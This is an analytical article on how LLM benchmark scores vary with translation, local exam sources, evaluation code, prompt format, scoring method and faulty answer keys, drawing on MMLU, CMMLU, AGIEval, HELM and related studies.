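Translating a question doesn't change its subject matter. A Chinese translation of Professional Law still tests American law, so a model with good Chinese and poor knowledge of the United States could get a low score on it. A reader might mistake that low score for a weakness in Chinese.

Singh and colleagues translated MMLU into 41 languages, mostly with Google Translate, and native speakers then corrected some of the results. The reviewers changed 36.9% of the translations they checked, so unchecked machine translations can contain many flaws. For Chinese, Singh and colleagues used a professional translation that OpenAI had released as MMMLU.

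They then ranked 14 models in each language on all the annotated questions, on the culturally agnostic ones and on the culturally sensitive ones. Compared with the ranking on all the questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones. Chinese and Hindi were among the languages with the most changes.

Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings, but part of the difference follows from the sizes of the two sets. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the annotated sample, so a ranking based on them will resemble the ranking on the whole sample. The set of 792 culturally sensitive questions is smaller, so its scores vary more by chance and would probably change the ranking more even if culture made no difference. A random set of 792 questions would have been a useful control.

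The large open models also scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions, averaging 66.8% against 61.6% on the culturally agnostic ones. Singh and colleagues point out that most of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models scored higher than in STEM and medicine. In a smaller test with 200 questions of each kind per language, the models did better on the agnostic questions. The result depends on which questions are in each set, so the scores alone don't show whether cultural content makes a question harder.

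### Translated tests and tests from local exams

Some benchmark builders collect questions from local exams instead of translating them. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries for *INCLUDE*. About 40% come from earlier benchmarks, including the Chinese questions, which come from CMMLU. A model's Chinese score on INCLUDE is therefore not independent of its CMMLU score.

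To compare languages, Romanou and colleagues made a smaller version of their benchmark with up to 550 questions per language, 500 from fields that involve regional knowledge and 50 from STEM. This makes the content more similar across languages, but the exams still differ. They warn that difficulty may vary between languages, and even within one language when the questions come from different exams.

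Romanou and colleagues found their best evidence of gaps in local knowledge in history questions. GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language that had both, except Telugu. This matches GPT-4's results on CMMLU. The researchers also tried naming the region in the prompt, but this didn't help most models, probably because the language already indicates the region.

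That clue is less reliable for Chinese, since several places with different laws and curricula use the language. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HKMMLU, a set of 26,698 questions, mostly from Hong Kong school exams, quizzes and similar sources. About 31% come from a Taiwanese benchmark, without its Taiwan-specific questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the 20 models tested, at 74.8%, and most of the models did better on CMMLU than on HKMMLU.

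Hong Kong uses Traditional Chinese characters and mainland China uses Simplified ones, but this difference explains little of the low scores. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the questions to Simplified Chinese, the average score fell only from 57.0% to 56.7%. Content and difficulty are likelier causes.

Scores by subject group suggest that the gap reflects the content of the questions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored almost the same on STEM (74.5% and 75.0%), but DeepSeek-V3 was 7.3 points ahead in the humanities. A model's performance can also differ between Chinese-speaking regions. A Llama model with extra training on text from Taiwan scored highest among the models compared on the Taiwanese benchmark but did poorly on HKMMLU.

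Cao and colleagues also gave 100 questions about Hong Kong to 24 local people with post-secondary education, who averaged 57.9%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.0%, a difference of less than one question. On the questions in Cantonese, the people averaged 63.4% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.2%.

*The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) has results for the same models on a translated test and a local one, both in Chinese:

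| Model | MMLU in Chinese translation | INCLUDE, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| qwen-max | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| glm-4.5 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

All three models come from Chinese companies. Two of them scored 8 to 12 points higher on the local questions. The third scored 4 points lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Better knowledge of China may explain the higher scores, but the INCLUDE questions also contain much less STEM. The paper gives several possible interpretations. One is that the two tests differ too much in content for their overall scores to be usefully compared. Another is that the tests are about equally hard for the models it studied.

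Changing the test can move a model's score by more than 10 points, even within the same language. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found the same on a larger scale in *MultiLoKo*. They collected 500 locally relevant questions for each of 31 languages and had people translate the English questions into the other 30. For the best models, scores on the local and translated questions could differ by more than 20 points, and some languages looked much harder or easier depending on the question set.

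### Results from 2025 and 2026 on the same questions

Studies that put the same questions to models in both languages come closest to measuring command of the language. Recent ones report small average differences between Chinese and English:

- In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), a November study of 25 models, accuracy in Chinese was 1.6 to 2.3 points below English, depending on the base model.
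- In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, models averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese.

Individual models can differ a lot from these averages, so the average gap of 2.6 points is a poor guide to how a particular model will do. On BrainBench, GPT-5.4 Think did 8.3 points worse in Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.6 did 6.0 points better and got the highest score of any model in either language.

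*XLGoBench* (2026) avoids local knowledge almost entirely by using algorithmic tasks, such as problems about graphs (networks of connected points). The tasks come from templates, so their difficulty can be set exactly and is the same in every language. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than in English on one graph task and about equally well on the others. On the easy versions, models got nearly everything right in all the languages. Differences appeared only on harder ones, so an easy test can hide a language gap.

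Differences of about two points are much smaller than the 12 to 15 points between the two sides of AGIEval in Tencent's tests. Most of that gap more likely comes from the different content of the two sides than from an unusually large advantage in Chinese, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and the two Hy4 models did about equally well on MMLU and CMMLU. Tencent's models could still have such an advantage, since none of these studies tested them.

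Equal scores don't prove that a model behaves the same way in both languages either. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports results for four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Overall accuracy was about the same in the two languages, but each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in only one language. These differences went both ways, so they largely cancelled out in the total. Some may have nothing to do with language, because a model can change its answer when it sees the same question twice. Asking each question twice in the same language would show how often this happens.

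One way to measure a language gap on MMLU-style questions is to compare a model's scores on the original MMLU and OpenAI's professional Chinese translation. Limiting both to the questions that Singh and colleagues classed as culturally agnostic removes much of the American content. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) has harder questions, with the same 11,759 in each of 29 languages. Language models translated them, and experts checked the translations for some languages. All of these questions were first written in English, which may favour English scores, so it is useful to also compare scores on a test translated from Chinese, such as the LogiQA pair.

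## Why does the same model get different scores on the same test?

In 2023, the language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU in one evaluation program and 48.8% in another. Both programs used the same questions and put five solved examples in each prompt. Differences in the evaluation code caused the gap, which was large enough to change which model ranked first.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

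Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, had a far lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Meta had adapted the original MMLU code, while the leaderboard ran a January 2023 version of EleutherAI's evaluation program. Hugging Face consulted members of the LLaMA and Falcon teams and ran eight models through both programs and Stanford's HELM.

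The prompts differed by a few words. HELM and EleutherAI's program added "Question:", and EleutherAI's also added "Choices:" and left out the line naming the subject. The original code took the most probable of the four letters, HELM wanted the model to write the right letter, and EleutherAI's program compared whole options. The table shows the resulting scores, in percent:

| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
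|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

With EleutherAI's program, Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B. With the original code, it scored 7.8 points lower and also fell behind LLaMA-30B. Falcon-7B ranked fifth with EleutherAI's program and last with the original code.

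The original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, so it mattered little here whether the prompt included the word "Question:" or whether the code compared four letters or read a generated one. The 15-point drop most likely came from scoring whole options. Hugging Face did not change one feature at a time, so its results can't prove this. But Alzahrani and colleagues later removed the subject line from MMLU prompts and found that the ranking hardly changed.

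Scoring whole options instead of letters lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest. When three of the models had to pick a letter, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, but they scored 33% to 35% on whole options. They may have recognised some right answers without being able to connect them to a letter.

Hugging Face considered choosing the program that gave the models the highest average score, because it would show more of what they can do. It said this was the original code, although HELM was slightly ahead in its own figures (42.6%, against 42.3% for the original code and 40.2% for EleutherAI's program). Contributors eventually changed EleutherAI's program to follow the original method, and Hugging Face began to rerun every model on the leaderboard.

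### HELM's rerun in 2024

Repairing one program did not make published scores comparable, because most developers run their own code. Mai and Liang therefore ran 25 models on all 57 subjects in HELM, with the same five solved examples per subject, and compared the results with the developers' own figures. The two differed by as much as 5.0 points, and in a clear pattern:

| Models | Number | Average change in HELM | Range |
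|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, PaLM 2) | 8 | −3.1 | −5.0 to −1.4 |
| Open | 17 | +0.5 | −3.5 to +1.8 |

All eight closed models scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open ones scored higher. Some developers had used unusual prompts or had not published their prompts in full. The published figures for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from internal versions that outsiders can't test.

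HELM may also have scored some closed models too low. It had to take the answer letter from generated text because services such as Anthropic's did not provide probabilities. Claude 3 replied in complete sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, by 0.9 points in the developers' figures but trailed it by 4.3 points in HELM.

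In the best-known mismatch, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4's score came from the ordinary method, which puts five examples in the prompt. Gemini Ultra's came from a method called chain of thought with uncertainty routing. The model writes many answers to each question, and the code takes the most common one if enough of them agree. Otherwise the code takes the model's single most probable answer. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary method, so it led GPT-4 by 3.6 points in Google's comparison but trailed by 2.7 when both used the same method.

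Mistral 7B, a small open model, has several scores on the same test. Its developer reported 60.1%, while HELM lists 56.6%. Using the corrected version of EleutherAI's evaluation program, Alzahrani and colleagues got 62.4% with five solved examples in the prompt and 59.6% with none.

### Solved examples

The same change to a prompt can help one model and hurt another. The CMMLU tests of 2023 show this for solved examples, which Li and colleagues found useful for base models but not for tuned ones:

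| Model | Kind | No examples | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Base | 34.9 | 39.8 | +4.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Base | 48.9 | 53.2 | +4.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Base | 60.9 | 61.9 | +1.0 |
| InternLM-20B | Tuned | 55.1 | 54.5 | −0.5 |
| BatGPT-15B | Tuned | 49.8 | 47.9 | −1.9 |
| ChatGLM-6B | Tuned | 40.8 | 37.5 | −3.3 |
| ChatGPT | Tuned | 53.2 | 55.5 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4 | Tuned | 68.9 | 71.0 | +2.1 |

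Li and colleagues suggest that base models need examples to understand the task, while tuned models have learned to follow plain instructions, so a prompt full of examples differs from what they were trained on. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 are tuned too, and both gained about 2 points with examples, so the explanation fits the open models in these tests but not every tuned model. Testing without examples favours the tuned open models, while testing with five examples favours the base models.

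The content of the examples seems to matter less. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the usual examples with trivial questions or questions from other subjects, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They also tried examples whose answers all had the same letter and reported that scores fell by 12 to 28 points. Most of that drop probably comes from a mismatched comparison. The scores with one-letter examples come from three hard subjects, while the baselines match the models' scores on all of MMLU. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored 35% to 43% with the one-letter examples and about 39% without any examples on what are probably the same three subjects.

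### Written reasoning and answers the program could not find

None of the six tuned models below improved overall on CMMLU when Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 58.8 | 52.8 | −6.0 |
| InternLM-Chat-20B | 53.5 | 43.3 | −10.2 |
| ChatGPT | 53.1 | 52.7 | −0.4 |
| Xverse-13B-Chat | 53.0 | 39.3 | −13.7 |
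| ChatGLM2-6B | 49.6 | 49.3 | −0.3 |
| BatGPT-15B | 45.3 | 42.9 | −2.4 |

ChatGLM2-6B rose from fifth to third place without getting better, and Baichuan2's lead over ChatGPT shrank from 5.6 points to 0.1.

The way the code found the answer explains part of the fall. It worked through the model's text in this order:

1. If the text begins with A, B, C or D, take that letter.
2. Otherwise, look for phrases such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, and then for looser phrases.
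3. If that fails, accept a letter if it is the only one in the text.
4. If that fails too, record "E", which is always wrong.

With chain of thought, Xverse's accuracy fell 13.7 points to 39.3%, mostly because the share of answers that the code could not read rose from 0.9% to about 20.7%. On the answers it could read, accuracy was about 49.5% (39.3 / 0.793), compared with 53.4% for direct answers, though the two sets may not contain the same mix of questions.

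The search patterns also suited some models better than others, because Li and colleagues wrote them after looking at replies from ChatGPT and ChatGLM. With five solved examples and no chain of thought, the code failed to read 6.4% of Baichuan2's answers but only 0.6% of ChatGLM2's. Baichuan2 scored 59.9% when the code compared the probabilities of the four letters and 54.4% when it searched the generated text. For ChatGLM2 the difference was 0.9 points. The CMMLU paper's appendix compares only these two scoring methods, because scoring whole options took too long.

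### The order and labels of the options

Changing the order of the options shouldn't matter to someone who knows the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether it matters to models, using 11 open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Phi families. In one experiment without solved examples, they moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question:

| Model | Normal order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
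|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

When the right answer was always A, Llama-2-7B rose from last place to first because it chose A so often. Its tuned version preferred B and rose eight places when the right answer was always B. No real test has such an answer key, so these scores measure the models' preferences for certain letters or positions. On the normal MMLU, right answers fall on all four letters, and much of the effect cancels out. Llama-2-7B's four scores, one for each letter, average 39.1%, close to its normal 41.8%.

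Shuffling the options at random is a more realistic test. When Alzahrani and colleagues did this on their edited set of three subjects, score changes ranged from −8.3 to +6.0 points, and Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth.

Kendall's τ (tau) summarises how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Of the 55 pairs that the eleven models form, 12 swapped places between the original and shuffled rankings, which gives a τ of 0.564. (The paper describes a rescaled τ in which 0 means a complete reversal, but its published scores give 0.564 without rescaling.) With only 300 questions, chance explains some of these swaps, so the experiment overstates how much shuffling would change a ranking on the full test.

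Replacing the letters A to D with other symbols lowered every model's score on the full MMLU and changed the ranking (Kendall's τ of about 0.7 against the original order). Ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" changed the ranking less, with τ above 0.9. Yi-6B was among the most sensitive models, falling from third place to seventh or eighth in some tests. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that it was overfitted to the benchmark's usual style, perhaps through leaked questions, but they could not check its training data.

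They also compared three ways of scoring:

- **Symbol scoring**, the usual comparison of the four letters, gave the highest scores and the strongest preference for certain letters.
- **Cloze scoring** shows the model the question without the list of options and compares how probable each option's text is as an answer. It removes almost all of the preference, but scores are usually low.
- **Hybrid scoring** shows all the options and then compares the probabilities of their texts, adjusted for length. The preference is weaker than with symbol scoring.

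Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring, though they admit that it doesn't fully stabilise rankings. It is close to the method that EleutherAI's program dropped in 2023. The two decisions had different goals, and neither goal settles which method is right. Hugging Face wanted the method that brings out the most ability, while Alzahrani and colleagues wanted the one least affected by a model's bias toward particular answer letters.

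OLMES, the evaluation code from the American research institute Ai2, tests models on ARC's school science questions in both a multiple-choice and a cloze layout and reports the higher score. Each model then gets the format that suits it, but always picking the better of two results biases scores slightly upward.

### The layout of the prompt

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, gave four OpenAI models the same MMLU content in plain text and in three common formats for structured text: Markdown, YAML and JSON. The best format for one generation was the worst for the next:

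| Model | Markdown | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (June 2023) | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k (June 2023) | 50.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4-32k (June 2023) | 81.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 81.2 | 73.9 |

The November version of GPT-4 leads the first GPT-3.5 model by 31.2 points with Markdown prompts but only 14.2 with JSON prompts. GPT-4 is clearly better either way. But when two models are 5 points apart, the prompt format could decide which one scores higher, even if every model gets an identical prompt.

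### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

The wording of the prompt affects reasoning models less, because they write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four evaluation programs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Each program used a different prompt, and the default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, ranged from 0 to 1.

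Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much between runs with the same setup. Developers' reported scores on this test also match independent results. However, the test has only 198 questions, so chance typically shifts a score by 3 points. A real effect of 1 or 2 points would be too small to detect here but could show up on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

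Epoch AI found larger differences between the companies that run open models for customers. Some returned empty answers or cut answers off early, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some answers, so a lower limit can cut it off before it gives a letter. An answer cut off this way scores zero, as did those the CMMLU code could not read. One provider did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Such faults affected newer models more than established ones.

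Developers have also changed how they find the answer in a model's response. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a model built mainly for Arabic, tested models without solved examples and let them reason before answering if they could. For MMLU-Pro, the harder revision of MMLU, another language model judged whether the answer was right, because exact matching can miss correct answers that are worded differently. The developers chose the judge after trial runs and checks by hand. This method avoids the failures of fixed search patterns, but the score depends partly on the judge.

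Tencent and Baidu still gave base models solved examples in 2026, so the findings about letters, examples and layout remain relevant to the MMLU, CMMLU and AGIEval scores that appear most often today.

### "AGIEval" can mean different tests

Two AGIEval scores with the same name can even come from different questions. Version 1.1, in the official AGIEval repository, fixes faulty answers and adds 2023 questions to the Gaokao biology, chemistry and physics tasks. Every multiple-choice question now has a single right answer, whereas some physics and law questions used to have several. The English tasks did not change.

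The repository reports separate results for English and Chinese multiple-choice questions and for all 20 tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, therefore has six AGIEval scores on version 1.1 alone:

| Prompt | English, multiple choice | Chinese, multiple choice | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 65.2 | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| Solved examples | 71.4 | 71.9 | 69.0 |

The score for all 20 tasks is the lowest in each row, probably because only it includes the two fill-in mathematics tasks. The official ranking for all tasks also mixes versions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 46.0 on version 1.1 ranks just above Qwen-7B's 45.6 on version 1.0, so their order means little.

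Developers' reports vary in the same way. In *Mistral 7B* (2023), the AGIEval score covers only the English multiple-choice questions, with three to five solved examples. The official repository lists that model at 44 for English with examples and 35.1 for all tasks without them. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) takes its Llama 2 figures from OpenCompass, a separate evaluation project, because Meta had reported only an English score.

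The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that its AGIEval covers both Chinese and English, but *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025) cites the model's 79.6% as its score on "English AGIEval". DeepSeek scores AGIEval from answers the model writes, but scores MMLU and CMMLU by comparing the probabilities of the options. Some of the difference between a model's AGIEval and MMLU scores in the DeepSeek report may therefore come from the scoring method.

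Evaluation code adds further versions:

- Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection, includes only the English tasks.
- EvalScope has 21 sets with 8,269 questions, because it counts SAT English twice, as the 2023 results table did. It keeps the law and physics questions with several right answers and asks for step-by-step reasoning by default. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, it counts the Gaokao English paper as English.

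The programs also mark the mathematics tasks differently. Zhong and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, so "0.5" could be marked wrong if the key had "1/2". EvalScope checks whether the two are mathematically equal, and Inspect Evals uses a language model to decide.

Lists that collect scores from many sources leave out most of the differences in how the test was run. LLM Reference's AGIEval list of November 2026 puts InternLM2-20B, at 53.0, directly above a small IBM model, Granite 4.0 H 1B, at 52.4. IBM used chain of thought and no solved examples. The entry for InternLM2 gives no such settings, and the list marks the evaluation code for the IBM score as "Not recorded". The two scores therefore can't show that a model with about a billion parameters nearly matches one with 20 billion.

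### What a report must state

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions and the same procedure. To let readers check this, a report needs to state:

- the version of the benchmark, the subjects or tasks it includes, the number of questions and how the average weights them
- the full text of the prompt, including the layout of the options
- the number of solved examples, which ones they are and their order
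- whether the model reasoned first, how many tokens it could use, the temperature, and how many answers the code combined into one
- how the code found the answer, and what share of answers it could not read
- the evaluation code and its exact version
- the exact version of the model, who ran it, and how many requests failed

Reports seldom give all of this. The share of unreadable answers is the item most worth asking for, because it takes one line to print, and readers who saw a figure like Xverse's 20% would know that the score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

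If some of these details differ or are missing, it is safest to rerun both models with the same code, although identical code can still favour one model, as the CMMLU search patterns and the JSON prompts did. Another option is to find the best setup for each model, giving every model the same number of attempts. Google did neither when it compared Gemini Ultra's best result with another model's ordinary one.

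Repeating a test under different setups also shows how much the setup matters. *SCORE* (2025) runs AGIEval with several differently worded prompts, and separately changes the order of the options and the randomness of the answers. If one model scores higher than another in every run, its lead doesn't depend on a favorable prompt. If their ranking changes between runs, a report should give each model's range of scores and leave the two unranked.

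## How many of the answer keys are wrong, and does it change the rankings?

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong Jun Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Only 1.4% have a key that marks the wrong option. The other faulty questions are unclear, or have no right option or more than one.

To build the MMLU-Redux dataset, fourteen experts checked and labelled 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. For each one, they asked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key marked that option. They searched the web for the original source and looked at its answer, but made their own decision. If they found no source, they used textbooks, government websites and similar references.

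| Fault | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | A Logical Fallacies item argues that Timothy is spoiled and therefore inedible, but the instruction to name the fallacy is missing | 2.5% |
| Unclear options | Astronomy options print 10¹⁶ as 1016 | 0.4% |
| No right option | A College Chemistry question lost its fifth option, which was the right one | 0.6% |
| Several right options | A Formal Logic key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same | 1.5% |
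| Wrong key | A Virology answer recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks | 1.4% |

The shares account for each subject's length. Because the experts checked only a sample, the 6.5% total could be off by about one percentage point either way. The paper also states that more than 9% of the checked questions are faulty, but its table lists 338 of 5,700, or 5.9%.

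Three annotators also labelled the same questions in five of the worst subjects. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement), was above 0.9 in College Chemistry and Formal Logic, but only 0.67 in Virology and 0.64 in Human Sexuality. Deciding whether a question is too vague to answer is partly subjective.

### Virology has the highest rate, Professional Law the most faults

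Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, including 33 with a wrong key. Many of these are easy, such as choosing the description of a pandemic. Most of the questions come from a virology textbook's online student material, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers got mixed up when someone copied them. Logical Fallacies had 26 faulty questions, College Chemistry 25, Professional Law 18 and Human Sexuality 17, while nine subjects had none.

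Virology has few questions, however, so it accounts for only about a tenth of MMLU's faulty ones. Professional Law accounts for about 30%. Most of its faulty questions have several defensible answers, and many questions don't say which jurisdiction's law applies.

Combining the error counts with the subject groups shows how unevenly the faults affect the group averages:

| Group | Faulty, weighted by question | Faulty, weighted by subject | Largest source |
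|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 8.5% | 6.2% | Professional Law (69% of the group's faults) |
| Social sciences | 3.8% | 4.3% | Professional Psychology (21%) |
| STEM | 3.9% | 4.4% | College Chemistry (21%) |
| Other | 8.7% | 9.5% | Virology (35%) |

A model that is equally good at everything could therefore score up to 4.7 points lower on the humanities than on STEM. This explains only part of the 11 to 20 point gap between those groups in the 2026 models discussed earlier.

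### The highest score a perfect model can get

Let e be the share of faulty questions, s the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m the share of faulty questions on which its answer matches the key. Then:

measured score = (1 − e) × s + e × m

A perfect model has s = 1. If every fault is a wrong key, the model never matches the faulty keys, so m = 0 and its score is 1 − e. With e = 6.5%, it would score 93.5%.

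The real ceiling is higher, because a perfect model would still get the point on some faulty questions. It would lose the point on every question with a wrong key, about half of those with two right options, and about three quarters of those with none, for a total of about 2.7 points. It would lose nothing on unclear questions if it could work out what they mean, and another 2.2 points if it had to guess at random. The ceiling for MMLU is therefore somewhere between 95% and 97%. Hy4 Base, which scored 91.6% in Tencent's tests, is about 4 to 6 points below it.

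In Virology, the ceiling is much lower. Out of 100 questions, a perfect model could expect to get:

- 43 points from the 43 sound questions
- 0 points from the 33 with a wrong key
- about 2 points from the 4 with several right options
- about 1 point from the 4 with no right option
- between 4 and 16 points from the 16 that are unclear

The total puts the ceiling on Virology at 50 to 62 points. The ten strong models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60%, so they had probably reached it. On the questions without errors alone, they scored between 86% and 93%.

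GPT-4o, for example, scored 60% on all the Virology questions and 91% on the sound ones. If every question were sound, its Virology score would presumably rise by 31 points. Virology supplies 166 of the 3,107 questions in the "other" group, so the group average would rise by 1.7 points (31 × 166 / 3,107). With the group's 13 subjects weighted equally, the rise would be 2.4 points (31 / 13). GPT-4o's score on the whole of MMLU would rise by only about 0.4 points.

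A model that matches many wrong keys may have memorised them. Gema and colleagues suspected this in Professional Law and Formal Logic, where some models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. But most of the faulty questions in these two subjects (11 of 18 and 9 of 13) have several right options, and a model that knows the material will often match the key on those without having memorised it. Matching keys that are simply wrong is better evidence of memorisation. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven other benchmarks and found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models.

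### Ranks within a subject

To show that faults affect rankings, Gema and colleagues compared scores on all questions with scores on the sound ones in five subjects. These are the results for five of their ten models in two of the subjects:

| Model | Virology, all | Virology, sound only | College Chemistry, all | College Chemistry, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 91 | 59 | 73 |
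| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 93 | 60 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 91 | 61 | 71 |
| Qwen2 72B | 56 | 88 | 65 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 93 | 53 | 76 |

The paper reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in Virology, but the 16th place is among all the models on Stanford's HELM ranking and the first place is among just ten. Within those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. The sample has only 43 sound Virology questions, so the difference between 93% and 91% is a single question.

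Some of the published score changes can't be the result of removing faulty questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 53% on all 100 College Chemistry questions, or 53 right answers, but 76% on the 75 sound ones, or 57 right answers. GPT-4 supposedly fell from 91% on Human Sexuality to 43% on the 83 sound questions. That would mean 47 wrong answers, but it got only about 12 wrong on all 131 questions. The two sets of scores probably come from different runs or prompts, so the table doesn't show how much the faults changed the rankings.

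### Ranks on the whole benchmark

*Think Twice* (2026), an October report on a new family of models, gives a cleaner comparison, testing base models on MMLU and MMLU-Redux with the same evaluation code. Without the five-example prompt, ten of the models scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher on MMLU-Redux than on MMLU, and their order did not change. With five examples, nine of them can be compared, and only one pair, 0.2 points apart on MMLU, swapped places.

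The choice of prompt mattered more than the faults. Adding five examples lowered one model's MMLU score from 77.4% to 71.9% and moved it from first to third among the nine models. Some of the gain on MMLU-Redux may also be unrelated to faults, because it has 100 questions per subject, which gives long subjects such as Professional Law less weight than in MMLU.

The formula above explains why the order is so stable. The measured gap between two models A and B is:

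measured gap = (1 − e) × (s_A − s_B) + e × (m_A − m_B)

Faulty questions that two models both get wrong lower their scores equally. Faulty questions can change which model ranks higher only if one matches the faulty keys more often than the other. If 6.5% of the questions are faulty and model A matches their keys 10 percentage points more often than model B, A gains 0.65 points on B. This could reverse a half-point lead, such as Hy4 Base's over DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on MMLU, but not a lead of several points.

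### CMMLU's 2%

Li and colleagues estimated that 2% of CMMLU questions have a wrong key or no right option. The same two faults affect 2.0% of MMLU questions, so the two benchmarks may have about equally reliable keys. MMLU's 6.5% error rate is higher because it also counts other kinds of fault. CMMLU's total share of faulty questions is unknown.

The estimate also rests on a small sample. Li and colleagues checked about 580 questions against online sources, so a 2% rate means roughly 12 faulty ones. With a sample that size, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 3.6%. They checked an average of nine questions per subject, so they would have had a 40% chance of finding no faults in a subject where one question in ten was faulty.

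Li and colleagues argued that a 2% error rate in CMMLU's answer keys does not compromise the results, because most models struggled to reach 60%. A model that scores 60% misses 40 questions in 100, and wrong keys explain at most two of those misses. But Hy4 Base scored 93.1% in 2026, so wrong keys could explain nearly a third of its 6.9 misses per 100. The argument therefore no longer holds for the strongest models. Their scores understate what they know, and the questions they miss are a poor guide to their weaknesses.

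The effect on rankings is smaller. Hy4 flash Base leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base by 0.9 points on CMMLU. If 2% of the questions are faulty and the two models are equally good on the rest, Hy4 flash Base would have to match the faulty keys 45 percentage points more often to get that lead, which is unlikely unless it had memorised them. If 6.5% are faulty, as in MMLU, a difference of 14 percentage points would be enough, which is more plausible.

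### AGIEval's corrected version

AGIEval has no published error rate, and Zhong and colleagues do not say how many labels they corrected in version 1.1. The changes affected three Gaokao science tasks and the two Chinese law tasks. These five tasks had 2,617 questions in the original version, a third of the benchmark and 55% of its Chinese part.

Some questions have several right answers, as the original exams allowed, so they are not errors in themselves. But correct answers to them can be marked wrong when the evaluation code accepts only one letter. Version 1.1 no longer has such questions. If they make up half of AGIEval's law questions, as they do in the JEC-QA dataset, this code would limit even a perfect model to about 50% on each law task. Its average would then be at most 95% over the 20 tasks and about 92% over the 12 Chinese ones. EvalScope avoids this with a separate prompt that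 asks for several letters.

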